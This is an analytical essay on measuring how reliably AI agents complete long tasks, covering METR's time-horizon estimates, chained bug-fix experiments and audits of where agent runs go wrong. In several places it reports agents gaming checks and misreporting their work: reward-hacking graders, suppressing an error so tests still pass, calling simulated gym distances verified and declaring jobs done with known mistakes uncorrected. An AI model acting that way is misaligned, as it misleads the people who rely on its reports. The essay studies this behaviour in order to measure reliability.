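METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve each time. With Claude Opus 4.6, some samples contain hardly any long tasks that the agent fails, so they don't show where its success rate drops below half. If the slope of the curve stays at 0.6, a horizon of 5.3 hours would mean a success rate of about 38% on a 12-hour job, and a horizon of 66 hours would mean about 74%.

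On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. A month later, METR (2026) ran a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. METR couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR judged its capability partly from past trends and information from Anthropic. The clearest weaknesses were that the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, in a separate, more open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success.

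### Why long tasks are hard to add

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. This excludes the cost of designing the tasks and assumes that every attempt succeeds. In METR's earlier data, people succeeded on just over a fifth of attempts at 12-hour tasks. If one attempt in four succeeded, METR would need about eight attempts per task to get two usable times, which helps explain why most of its long tasks have estimated lengths.

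Long tasks are also hard to grade automatically. A script has to accept every good solution and reject every shortcut, which is manageable for a single function but much harder for a project that a skilled person could complete in many ways. For the January update, METR removed 15 existing tasks and rewrote the definitions of 40, usually because a description was confusing, the grader had errors or agents could easily reward-hack the task.

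The self-contained design of METR's tasks also limits their length, because most work that takes a person months involves colleagues, managers or customers. None of the tasks includes a back-and-forth with a human. According to METR's note on limitations, there is therefore no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean. It could describe an agent that completes a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or one that needs no feedback at all. If METR added longer tasks of the same kind, it would be measuring large solitary projects, which are a small and unusual part of long human work.

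Designers also choose tasks by difficulty. Like most benchmark developers, METR mainly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years, since a task that every agent fails doesn't show which agent is better. This selection can bias a forecast in either direction. Leaving out work that looks hopeless for AI makes the long tasks in the suite easier than typical long work, so a forecast based on them will be too high, while excluding work that models can already do has the opposite effect.

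The last problem is that AI companies train their models extensively on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the company adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. This works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for any benchmark task with an automatic grader. METR argues in its note that an evaluator who wanted gradable tasks that don't overstate real performance would have to build more realistic ones than AI companies build for training, which is hard. This bias makes forecasts too high, and adding more automatically graded tasks doesn't remove it.

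### Passing the tests and doing acceptable work

METR also had agents' work judged as a whole, as a colleague would judge it, to see how much automatic grading affected the results. It reports that performance "drops substantially" under this scoring. A change to a program can pass all its tests and still be badly organised, undocumented or inconsistent with the rest of the code.

In the benchmark SWE-bench, agents try to fix reported faults in public software projects, and a fix counts as successful if it passes the project's own tests. The news summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers of such projects rejected half of the changes that had passed, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

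If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, an agent's success rate could never exceed 50%, even on the shortest tasks, so it would have no 50% time horizon above zero. Its work could still be useful, since maintainers also send back work by people, and some rejected changes may need only a few minutes of tidying. METR's human times come from attempts that the same scripts graded, so a fair holistic horizon would have to hold people to the stricter standard too, which would make the recorded task lengths longer.

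How far a benchmark overstates success therefore depends on how a company decides whether to accept an agent's code. A company that accepts any code that passes its tests can expect a success rate close to the benchmark's. If an engineer reviews every change, the company should expect to accept less of the code, but it will also catch faults that would otherwise go into service.

### The November 2026 update

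METR responded to these problems in November 2026 with a new round of tests on public models, concentrating on abilities that could speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. Progress on some capabilities remained exponential, but models were still weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding.

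Two of the new tasks have no answer that a script could check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which is hard to reconcile with METR's rating of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", so models had improved at designing evaluations but were still not dependable at it.

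In the database migration and similar jobs, an agent has to make judgments that nobody can check immediately, such as whether a short interruption is acceptable. A longer time horizon on automatically graded tasks is weak evidence that the agent will make these judgments well. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to verify, which include those that depend on such judgments.

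### How much the analysis changes the estimates

The automatically graded tasks provide enough data to fit a curve, but the estimated time horizon depends on which curve is used. METR tried about ten alternatives in its March 2026 note. For recent models, reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

Most of this sensitivity comes from the easy tasks. Strong agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few minutes. A steep logistic curve would give such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve is flatter and stays above 50% until tasks are longer. METR showed this by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the change only improved the agent's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. A company that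 relied on the original fit would have overestimated the agent on very long tasks and underestimated it on tasks of an hour or two.

METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the agent's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the best predictions, probably because the suite has too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each.

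In October 2026, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian started from that shared-slope curve and relaxed another assumption. In METR's curve, every tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend but not fall, and estimated its shape from all the models' results together. In their fuller version, a task's difficulty depends on its human time, its family and a deviation specific to that task. The new estimates predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope curve did.

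The finding that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes implies that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the first range quickly after GPT-4, but forecasters should not have assumed that the same improvement would carry them across the second. Difficulty rises almost steadily outside the 2-to-30-minute range, which is somewhat reassuring about horizons measured in hours. But with so few long tasks, a second flat stretch or a sudden steep one above 16 hours could easily go unnoticed.

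The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from the model's very high scores on five machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Even so, a few tasks can greatly change an estimate near the edge of the suite. Changes to the tasks were also the main reason GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% in the January update.

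The recorded task lengths also contain errors. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately those whose lengths METR overestimated, so an agent that passes them seems more capable than it is. METR tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result suggests that the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 should be 25% to 40% lower, but METR considers the method very uncertain and could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

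Another problem with the human times has the opposite effect. METR ignores failed attempts when it calculates a task's length, because people often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task. But if somebody works for six hours and doesn't finish, the task probably takes that person more than six hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis from late November (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. It also tested what would happen if METR's professionals were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another. This systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

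These corrections use different data and methods, so a forecaster can't simply add them up. They leave the level of the horizon uncertain by at least a factor of two and don't clearly show whether METR's published figures are too high or too low.

### What a 99% horizon would require

Many companies need much higher reliability than 50% or 80%. In its note on limitations, METR mentions work that is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. The fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 would put the model's 98% horizon at about one minute, but hardly any data supports the curve that far from its middle.

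The note estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length to measure a 99% horizon. It would need that many because, if an agent passes all of n tasks, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its failure rate on similar tasks is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 tasks. A perfect score on the 31 long tasks in METR's suite would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 9%. At the price in the earlier example, timing humans twice on each of 300 32-hour tasks would take 19,200 hours and cost more than six million dollars.

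The tasks would have to be varied, because a rare failure may occur in only one type of work, and no agent will show it on a suite that omits that type. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them had faulty graders that rejected every solution, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### The trend and the level

METR has not defended the precision of its individual estimates. Its note on limitations, written nine months after the original paper, says that nobody should care whether one model scores 10% or 20% above another. The note does defend the long-run trend, in which the time horizon of the best agents doubled about every six to seven months from 2019.

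The trend should be more reliable than the individual horizons. If every recorded task length were twice the true one, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. Even an error that affects only the newest models makes a limited difference, because the horizons cover such a wide range. METR's estimates rise from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, in March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. That is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 were only six hours, the doubling time would be 5.2 months, about 15% longer.

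ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports METR on this point, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either. But the recent trend is less certain than the long-term one. When METR changed its suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

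An error that grows with task length could also distort the trend, and neither METR nor its critics can rule one out. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, notes that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent mistake in estimating those times would misstate how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks. Their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the horizon would then have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

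The trend is of limited help to a company deciding whether to use an agent now. It indicates how quickly horizons have grown, but the chance that today's agent will finish a particular 12-hour job depends on its success rate on METR's tasks of that length and on how closely the job resembles those tasks.

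## Controlled experiments: short stages against one continuous run

A controlled experiment can narrow down the reasons agents fail more often on longer tasks, which the success curve alone can't show. The researcher runs the same agent on the same stages under two conditions. In one, the agent starts each stage from a checkpoint where all the earlier work is correct. In the other, it works through the stages in order, starting each one from the results of its own earlier work.

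Each stage is the same piece of work in both conditions, so harder stages can't explain a difference. Error compounding can't explain it either, because the agent attempts every stage whatever happened before. If an agent can switch the shop's programs over to a correctly copied database but not to its own copy, something left over from its earlier work caused the failure. That could be changed state, such as files and tables, or the text of the earlier run, which is still in the model's context. Some experiments vary these two separately.

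### Chains of bug fixes

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on software maintenance. They collected 304 real bug reports from 54 public Python projects and arranged them in 100 chains, nearly all of which contain three bugs. The bugs in each chain come from one project and appear in the order its developers fixed them, and their fixes overlap in at least some files, functions or classes.

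Seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted the chains in three ways. In the first, the agent started each bug from code that already contained the developers' own fixes for all earlier bugs. In the second, the agent kept its own earlier changes but began a new conversation for each bug. In the third, it kept both its changes and the conversation. In all three, the agent had at most 100 turns and 30 minutes per bug.

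The share of bugs fixed fell from 58.9% with a correct repository (the project's stored code) to 36.5% when the agents inherited their own changes. Keeping the conversation as well made almost no difference (36.9%). The table gives averages over the seven models for the 97 chains of exactly three bugs.

| What the agent starts from | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' earlier fixes | 55% | 63% | 65% |
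| Its own earlier changes | 56% | 35% | 22% |
| Its own earlier changes and conversation | 55% | 35% | 23% |

Agents that started from correct code fixed more of the later bugs than of the first bugs, so the later bugs weren't harder in themselves. The three conditions also gave nearly the same result on the first bug, where the agent had inherited nothing yet.

An agent can harm later work by changing too much or too little. While fixing the second bug in a chain from DSPy, a programming library, GPT-5.5 also edited a file that the developers had left unchanged. The third fix involved the same file, and afterward four tests that had previously passed failed. When the agent started from the correct version of the repository, it fixed the third bug without trouble. In another chain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a script that reproduced the second bug but never changed the faulty file. Among the failures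 that the researchers could trace to a single shared file, changing too little was about nine times as common as changing too much.

The agent isn't always at fault. Developers often reorganise related code while they fix a bug, and the tests for a later bug may depend on the reorganised code. In a chain from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the developers changed five files, while the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent sometimes couldn't have inferred from the earlier reports what the later tests would require. An agent that starts from the developers' fixes already has these changes.

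The grading may also exaggerate the drop. A fix counts only if the tests that passed in the developers' version just before that fix still pass, and those can include tests for earlier bugs. An agent that fails to fix the first bug may therefore be marked as failing the second, even if its fix for the second works.

### How large the drop is

The paper's figures are inconsistent. The main results show a drop of 22 percentage points. An appendix breaks the results down by the bugs' source dataset, averaged over the same models and settings, and shows a drop of between 2 and 10 points in every group, so no weighting of the groups can produce 22. Weighted by the number of chains, the groups average about 57% from a correct repository and just under 50% in sequence, a drop of about 7 points. Every breakdown shows a drop, so the effect is probably real, but it may be only a third as large as the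 main results show.

Jin and colleagues also found that, with the simplest way of managing the context, 318 of 663 failures on later bugs (48%) were on bugs that the same agent fixed when it started from a correct repository. They attribute all 318 to inherited changes, but some would occur by chance, because an agent with a 65% chance of fixing a bug will quite often succeed on one attempt and fail on another with nothing inherited. Running the correct-repository condition twice would have shown how many. The total of 663 also doesn't match the main results, where the success rates imply roughly 900 failures on later bugs in these runs.

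The result is different for a company that needs every fix in a chain to work. The agents fixed all the bugs in a chain 20.0% of the time when each fix started from a correct repository, and 17.0% of the time when they worked in sequence. The 20.0% is in effect the prediction from separate stages, so the horizon residual is small, at ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16. A sample of 100 chains is too small to measure it precisely.

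The success rate can drop a lot per bug but only a little per chain, because most of the drop comes after the first failure, when the chain has already failed. Working in sequence, Claude Opus 4.7 fixed the third bug in 24% of chains and completed 18% of chains without any failure. It therefore fixed the third bug only about one time in ten after an earlier failure, compared with 72% of the time from a correct repository. Part of this gap may arise because chains with an early failure are harder than average. Forecasts based on separate tests would have slightly overestimated how often whole chains succeed and greatly overestimated the number of working fixes.

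### Sequences of whole features

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences longer than three bug fixes, built from the history of seven public software projects in five programming languages. For each project, it groups the developers' changes between two releases into 9 to 23 milestones, for a total of 98. Each milestone is a coherent piece of work, such as moving a program to a new version of a library. The agent receives the requirements for a milestone once it has submitted the milestones on which that one depends, whether or not those submissions were correct. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding scaffold Claude Code, took an average of 2.7 hours and 1,891 turns per project.

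The main score gives partial credit. Recall is the share of the required new tests that pass. Precision falls when the agent breaks tests that should keep passing:

Precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

Score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent passes 8 of 10 required tests but breaks 20 others, its recall is 80%, its precision is 31% and its score is 45%. An agent can easily break existing tests, because the average milestone has more than 6,000 of them, compared with 17 required tests.

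When agents attempted each milestone separately, starting from the developers' code, they scored about 80% or more. The best score in a continuous run was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Even the agent that most often passed every test, Gemini 3 Pro, did so on only 13.37% of milestones, and the milestones that agents completed were mostly early ones.

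The 80% and 38% scores don't fit the formula for the horizon residual, because the residual compares two chances of finishing the whole task, and these scores are averages per milestone, with partial credit. A prediction for a whole project must combine the chances of fully completing each milestone. The average project has 14 milestones, so an agent with an 85% chance on each would complete all of them only about 10% of the time, even if earlier work did not make later milestones harder. Since no agent fully completed more than about 13% of milestones, the observed rate for whole projects was probably zero or close to it, and the residual would be infinite or too uncertain to use.

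The success rates from separate stage tests may also describe stages that could never occur in a single run. Each test starts from the developers' version of the earlier work, but Peng and colleagues point out that an agent's own solution can be just as valid and still not fit the next checkpoint.

The design also partly explains the high scores on separate milestones. Annotators had a strong agent attempt each milestone on its own, looked at the tests it failed, and added whatever was missing from the written requirements. After several rounds, leading models scored 80% to 90%. These additions don't explain the gap between separate milestones and the continuous run, because agents had the same requirements in both conditions. But few companies write instructions this complete, so their agents would probably do worse even on separate milestones.

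The two parts of the score help explain the decline. Agents kept adding new features at a nearly constant rate until late in the run, so they had not lost the ability to write code. But they also broke existing features and often left them broken, and each new milestone started from worse code. Continuity did help in the middle of a project, when agents needed up to 17% fewer turns than when they did the same milestones separately, because they already knew the code. They later lost this advantage as they spent more effort on accumulated errors.

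A test at the end of each stage doesn't catch all of this damage. An agent working on nushell, a command-line program, had to make certain misplaced commands produce an error. It deleted the function that detected these commands and suppressed the error across much of the program. The tests still passed because another part of the code happened to catch the misplaced commands. But later work might need the deleted function.

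### Errors in the text the model sees

Both coding experiments mainly concern inherited files, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of inherited text in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of 100 common words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the researchers name one word and the model adds that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake doesn't automatically make the next turn incorrect.

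In the main experiment, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They kept the position and format the same. Even after a history with no errors, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Adding errors lowered their accuracy further. Three much larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect after a correct history but also became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in a likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

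The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for correct answers instead of likely ones. The conversation also didn't keep their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each answer afresh, which may have helped. Many current agents use thinking models, so it matters whether this result holds beyond Qwen3.

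Later experiments suggest that thinking only partly protects models from earlier mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 thinking models a problem along with a wrong solution and told them to check the solution before writing their own. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, dropped from 52% correct without the wrong solution to 19% with it. GPT-5 dropped from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%, but on some other sets of problems these two didn't drop. Telling open models that the solution was wrong did not generally restore their accuracy. These results don't contradict the Qwen3 result, because a wrong answer to the same problem is probably more misleading than an old mistake in a running total.

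Results from conversations are similarly mixed. On one type of task in *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, 17 models averaged 61.3 points when they worked from their own earlier replies and 75.1 when they saw only the user's messages. With thinking on, working from its own replies still lowered Qwen 3.6 Plus's score by 13 points but did not lower DeepSeek V4 Pro's. On a memory task, the models did slightly better with their own replies than without them.

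Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took 2,973 finished conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by only 0.027 across the five models. In a smaller subset, it rose by 0.069 with this short replacement and by 0.068 when the researchers repeated the word until it was as long as the original reply. What the model had written therefore mattered more than how much. (Length does matter elsewhere: *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work in which even blank space lowered accuracy.)

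The average effect is small, but some individual effects are large. The researchers selected 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it got the whole task at once. In 64% of them, at least one replacement of a single reply improved the result, although most of the replacements they tried changed nothing. Trying several replacements makes a lucky improvement more likely, but on a subset with Qwen3-14B the gain was larger than from running the conversation again.

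None of these models had to work as an agent on a live system, where a failed command or test can expose an earlier mistake. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, but without a control they couldn't establish that the earlier errors caused the later ones. The bug-fixing chains did have a control. Keeping the old conversation there neither helped nor hurt most models, and it raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 42.2% to 46.8%. For coding agents, damaged files currently look like a bigger problem than a record of past mistakes.

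### Four bands of task length

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) compares more tasks, but with less control. Ten open-weight models attempted 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, three times in each of two scaffolds, and completed 23,392 runs. In the simpler scaffold, average pass@1 was 76.3% on tasks estimated to take a human up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on those estimated at 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% at 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% at 2 hours or more.

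The researchers propose four measures:

- The reliability decay curve plots pass^k against the length band, although the main results use pass@1.
- The graceful degradation score gives partial credit for the parts of a task that an agent completes, weighted by importance.
- The variance amplification factor divides the variation in success among longer tasks by the variation among shorter ones.
- The meltdown onset point is the step at which the agent's mix of tools suddenly becomes more varied, measured over five steps. The researchers take this as a sign that its behaviour has become incoherent.

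The partial-credit score is useful on long tasks, where few runs succeed completely. The variance factor adds very little information beyond the average success rates. The variance of pass-or-fail results is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is highest when p is 50%. Qwen3 32B passed 72.7% of runs in the two shorter bands and 48.8% in the two longer ones. Those rates alone imply a factor of 0.250/0.198, or 1.26, which matches the published figure. The meltdown measure is also questionable. It would miss an agent that repeats one call forever, because repetition makes the mix of tools less varied, and it might flag an agent that has simply moved from reading files to editing and testing them.

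The ranking of the models changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air came first on the shortest tasks, with 94.9%, but fourth on the longest, with 66.7%, where the top three passed 80% to 83%. The top four were within two points of each other on the shortest tasks, less than the margin of error, so those tasks couldn't reliably rank them. The change was clearer among the lower-ranked models. Qwen3 30B fell from 76% of runs passed in the shortest band to 34% in the longest, while Mistral Small 3.2 fell from 74% to 56%. A company choosing between these two on short tasks could not have predicted that difference.

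The type of work mattered even more. From the shortest band to the longest, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may require only 4 to 8 tool calls, against 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. Human time is therefore a poor measure for comparing how much an agent has to do in different types of work.

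This design can't separate length from difficulty, because each band contains different tasks. A short software task might be to fix one function, and a very long one to convert a program from Python 2 to Python 3. The conversion also requires different knowledge and has more ways to go wrong at each step. Some long runs may also have failed because they ran out of budget. The researchers stopped a run after 120,000 input tokens, and they expected the longest tasks to need about 60 steps but gave the step limit as 50 in one place and 70 in another.

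Khanal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reliability falls faster than error compounding predicts. They treat a task in the third band as four short ones and raise the short-task success rate to the fourth power. This formula predicts 33% for Qwen3 30B, which achieved 22%. But eight of the ten models beat its predictions. DeepSeek V3, for example, achieved 85% against a prediction of 74%. The factor of four is also too low if it is meant to reflect human time, since even a 30-minute task is six times as long as a 5-minute one. A higher factor would lower the predictions and make the real decline look even slower by comparison. As with METR's data, a mix of easy and hard tasks could produce this slow decline.

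### From an experiment to a deployment

The experiments that hold the work constant give good evidence that inherited state and history affect an agent's later performance. When researchers changed only the share of errors in a history, later accuracy changed. When they replaced an agent's earlier code with the developers' code, the agent fixed more of the same bugs. The size of these effects depends on conditions the researchers chose, so it may differ for a particular company.

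These experiments used work in which the stages depend on each other. Jin and colleagues kept only chains whose fixes had code in common and in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of the bugs when starting from a correct repository. Deng and colleagues used 201 of the 373 changes in a scikit-learn release, and those they left out tended to have few links to other work. An agent that handles unrelated requests would inherit fewer problems from its earlier work, so a forecast for it based on the gap between short stages and continuous runs in these experiments would be too pessimistic.

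Nobody reviewed the agents' work between stages, and a review might have caught a half-finished fix before the next job began. But most of the chains had only three bugs, and an agent that maintains the same system for a year could inherit far more damage, including damage that no test has revealed.

A company can measure the effect if it has a series of past jobs with known correct results. It would run the agent on each job separately, repeating these runs to see how much the results vary by chance, and then on the whole series in one continuous run. Peng and colleagues note that the choice of starting point matters. A separate run that starts with an empty conversation leaves out the burden of a long history, so one that starts with a normal amount of history may be more relevant to a forecast. If the agent does much worse on the later jobs in the continuous run, the company has a reason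 to check and repair the agent's work before the next job builds on it.

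## Step-by-step audits: where long runs go wrong

Experiments such as the chained bug fixes show that an agent's earlier work can spoil its later work, but not where ordinary runs first go wrong. To find that out, researchers audit runs by reading the trajectory and judging each step. A benchmark score doesn't contain this information. An agent that misread its instructions at step 2 fails just like one that broke a working solution at step 40, and an agent that deleted someone's files still passes if it reached the right answer.

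### How an audit works

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, audited 2,518 runs: 1,851 from Terminal-Bench, 565 from SWE-bench and similar software-repair benchmarks, and 102 from BixBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. The annotators judged the agent's reasoning and action at each step, but not the observation it got back. They marked a step wrong if it met three conditions: the agent committed to a decision instead of just looking around, the decision was wrong given the evidence it had at that point, and the decision led away from a solution. In the database migration, a query that finds nothing useful would not be a mistake, but deleting the old database while customers are still writing to it would be.

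Two annotators independently looked for each run's first mistake, meaning its earliest wrong step, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake. For the software and command-line runs, the audit has a label for every step. A language model sorted the 6,967 wrong steps into 78 types in 10 families, and classed each step as an origin (a new error) or a consequence of an earlier error.

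Other auditors define the start of a failure differently. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), whose *CodeTracer* collection supplied many of these runs, began with the failing test and traced the error back until nothing earlier explained it. Wang and colleagues had a language model find the earliest error that led to failure in each of 95 runs, most of them by teams of agents. People had already marked a decisive mistake in 88 of those runs, and the model's choice was within one step of theirs in only 59% of them.

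### Recovery after the first mistake

In the audit by Rahman and colleagues, the agent made at least one mistake in 1,122 runs and still solved the task in 30.5% of them. In 38.5%, its later reasoning showed no sign that it had noticed the first mistake. In 72.6%, it took further actions or declared the job done without correcting anything. These figures are averages, and the results differed greatly between two kinds of work.

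| | Software repair | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a mistake that still solved the task | 72% | 19% |
| Chance that a step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance that a step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Failed runs whose last step was correct in itself | 70.7% | 87.6% |

Command-line tasks account for about three quarters of the runs with a mistake, so the 30.5% recovery rate mostly reflects them. If each kind of task had the same number of runs with a mistake, the rate would be about 45%. A company should not use the average to forecast recovery in either kind of work.

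Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software repair, a failing test or error message exposes a mistake even if the agent missed it in its reasoning, as happened in 76% of cases. Command-line agents usually noticed their mistakes but had no equally clear way to confirm a repair. Within each kind of work, recovery rates differed by no more than two percentage points between agents that had noticed the mistake and those that hadn't. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their mistakes only about one time in seven.

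If this explanation is right, a benchmark with good tests will overestimate reliability in jobs where errors stay hidden, such as a migration that breaks a program weeks later. But the audit can't rule out that the command-line tasks were simply harder, because it didn't vary the feedback while keeping the task the same. The researchers call the recovery results "directional".

They also found the same pattern under four scaffolds, with differences that depended on the tasks rather than the scaffold design. The comparison was not controlled, because the scaffolds had not all run the same tasks. *ProbeAgent* (2026) offers some support. In its 1,244 explained failures, from 22 combinations of model and scaffold, some specific errors persisted when either the model or the scaffold changed.

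Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, looked at how much time agents have to recover. In half of 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. By around step 12, half the runs had passed the point of no return, after which the annotators saw no successful correction. Half had shown a visible sign of trouble by around step 16, so a supervisor who waits for such a sign may often intervene too late. However, the point of no return was labelled in hindsight, and a better agent might have recovered after it. The two annotators of each run also reviewed the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made them agree more.

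More steps don't help much once an agent has gone wrong. In Li and colleagues' runs, raising the limit from 20 steps to 40 increased Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 30% to 38%. Raising it to 100 added under four points, and further increases added nothing. GPT-5 gained nothing from limits above 40.

Agents often have the information they need to catch an error. In 72% of the failed runs they studied, Wang and colleagues found evidence against the error that was available before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures don't show how often successful agents ignore similar evidence. Agents doing research projects show the same weakness. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that in 82.5%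 of 800 analyses, the agent had recognised a problem and left it uncorrected.

### Origins and consequences

The most common mistakes in the audit by Rahman and colleagues are faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeats of something that has already failed. They make up 45% of all mistakes, but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors make up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes.

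One false belief can produce many faulty actions. Suppose the agent in the migration wrongly assumes the new database accepts dates in the old format. It writes an import command, which the database rejects, and then tries four variations that fail for the same reason. An auditor would count six mistakes, but the false assumption caused the five faulty actions, so teaching the agent to write tidier commands would not have prevented them.

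The classification supports this, with 69% of reasoning errors counted as origins but only 35% of faulty actions. Faulty actions are so common, though, that they still make up about 35% of all origins, compared with about 41% for planning and reasoning errors combined. So some invalid commands are new errors rather than results of earlier ones.

These family-level figures are more reliable than any ranking of the 78 types. When a second language model repeated the classification, agreement between the two models (kappa) was 0.66 on the family and 0.64 on whether a mistake was an origin or a consequence, but only 0.30 on the exact type. For instance, the models often disagreed about whether a mistake was a false assumption or a misdiagnosed cause.

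### Why wrong steps cluster

In the table, a step is 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. The share of mistakes that are origins also falls, from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Both results suggest that errors lead to more errors, which is how Rahman and colleagues interpret them.

The ratio alone can't show that earlier errors cause later ones, for the same reason that a falling hazard across METR's tasks can't show that the hazard falls within a task. An agent might have a 1% chance of getting each step wrong in nine runs out of ten, and a 50% chance in the tenth, on a task beyond its ability. Even if earlier steps had no effect on later ones, a step would be wrong, over all the runs together, 43% of the time after a wrong step and 3.6% of the time after a correct one, a ratio of about 12. The controlled experiments with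 chained bug fixes are better evidence of causation.

Whatever causes mistakes to cluster, one confirmed mistake is a good reason for a supervisor to stop and check the run, because either the agent has damaged something or the task is too hard for it.

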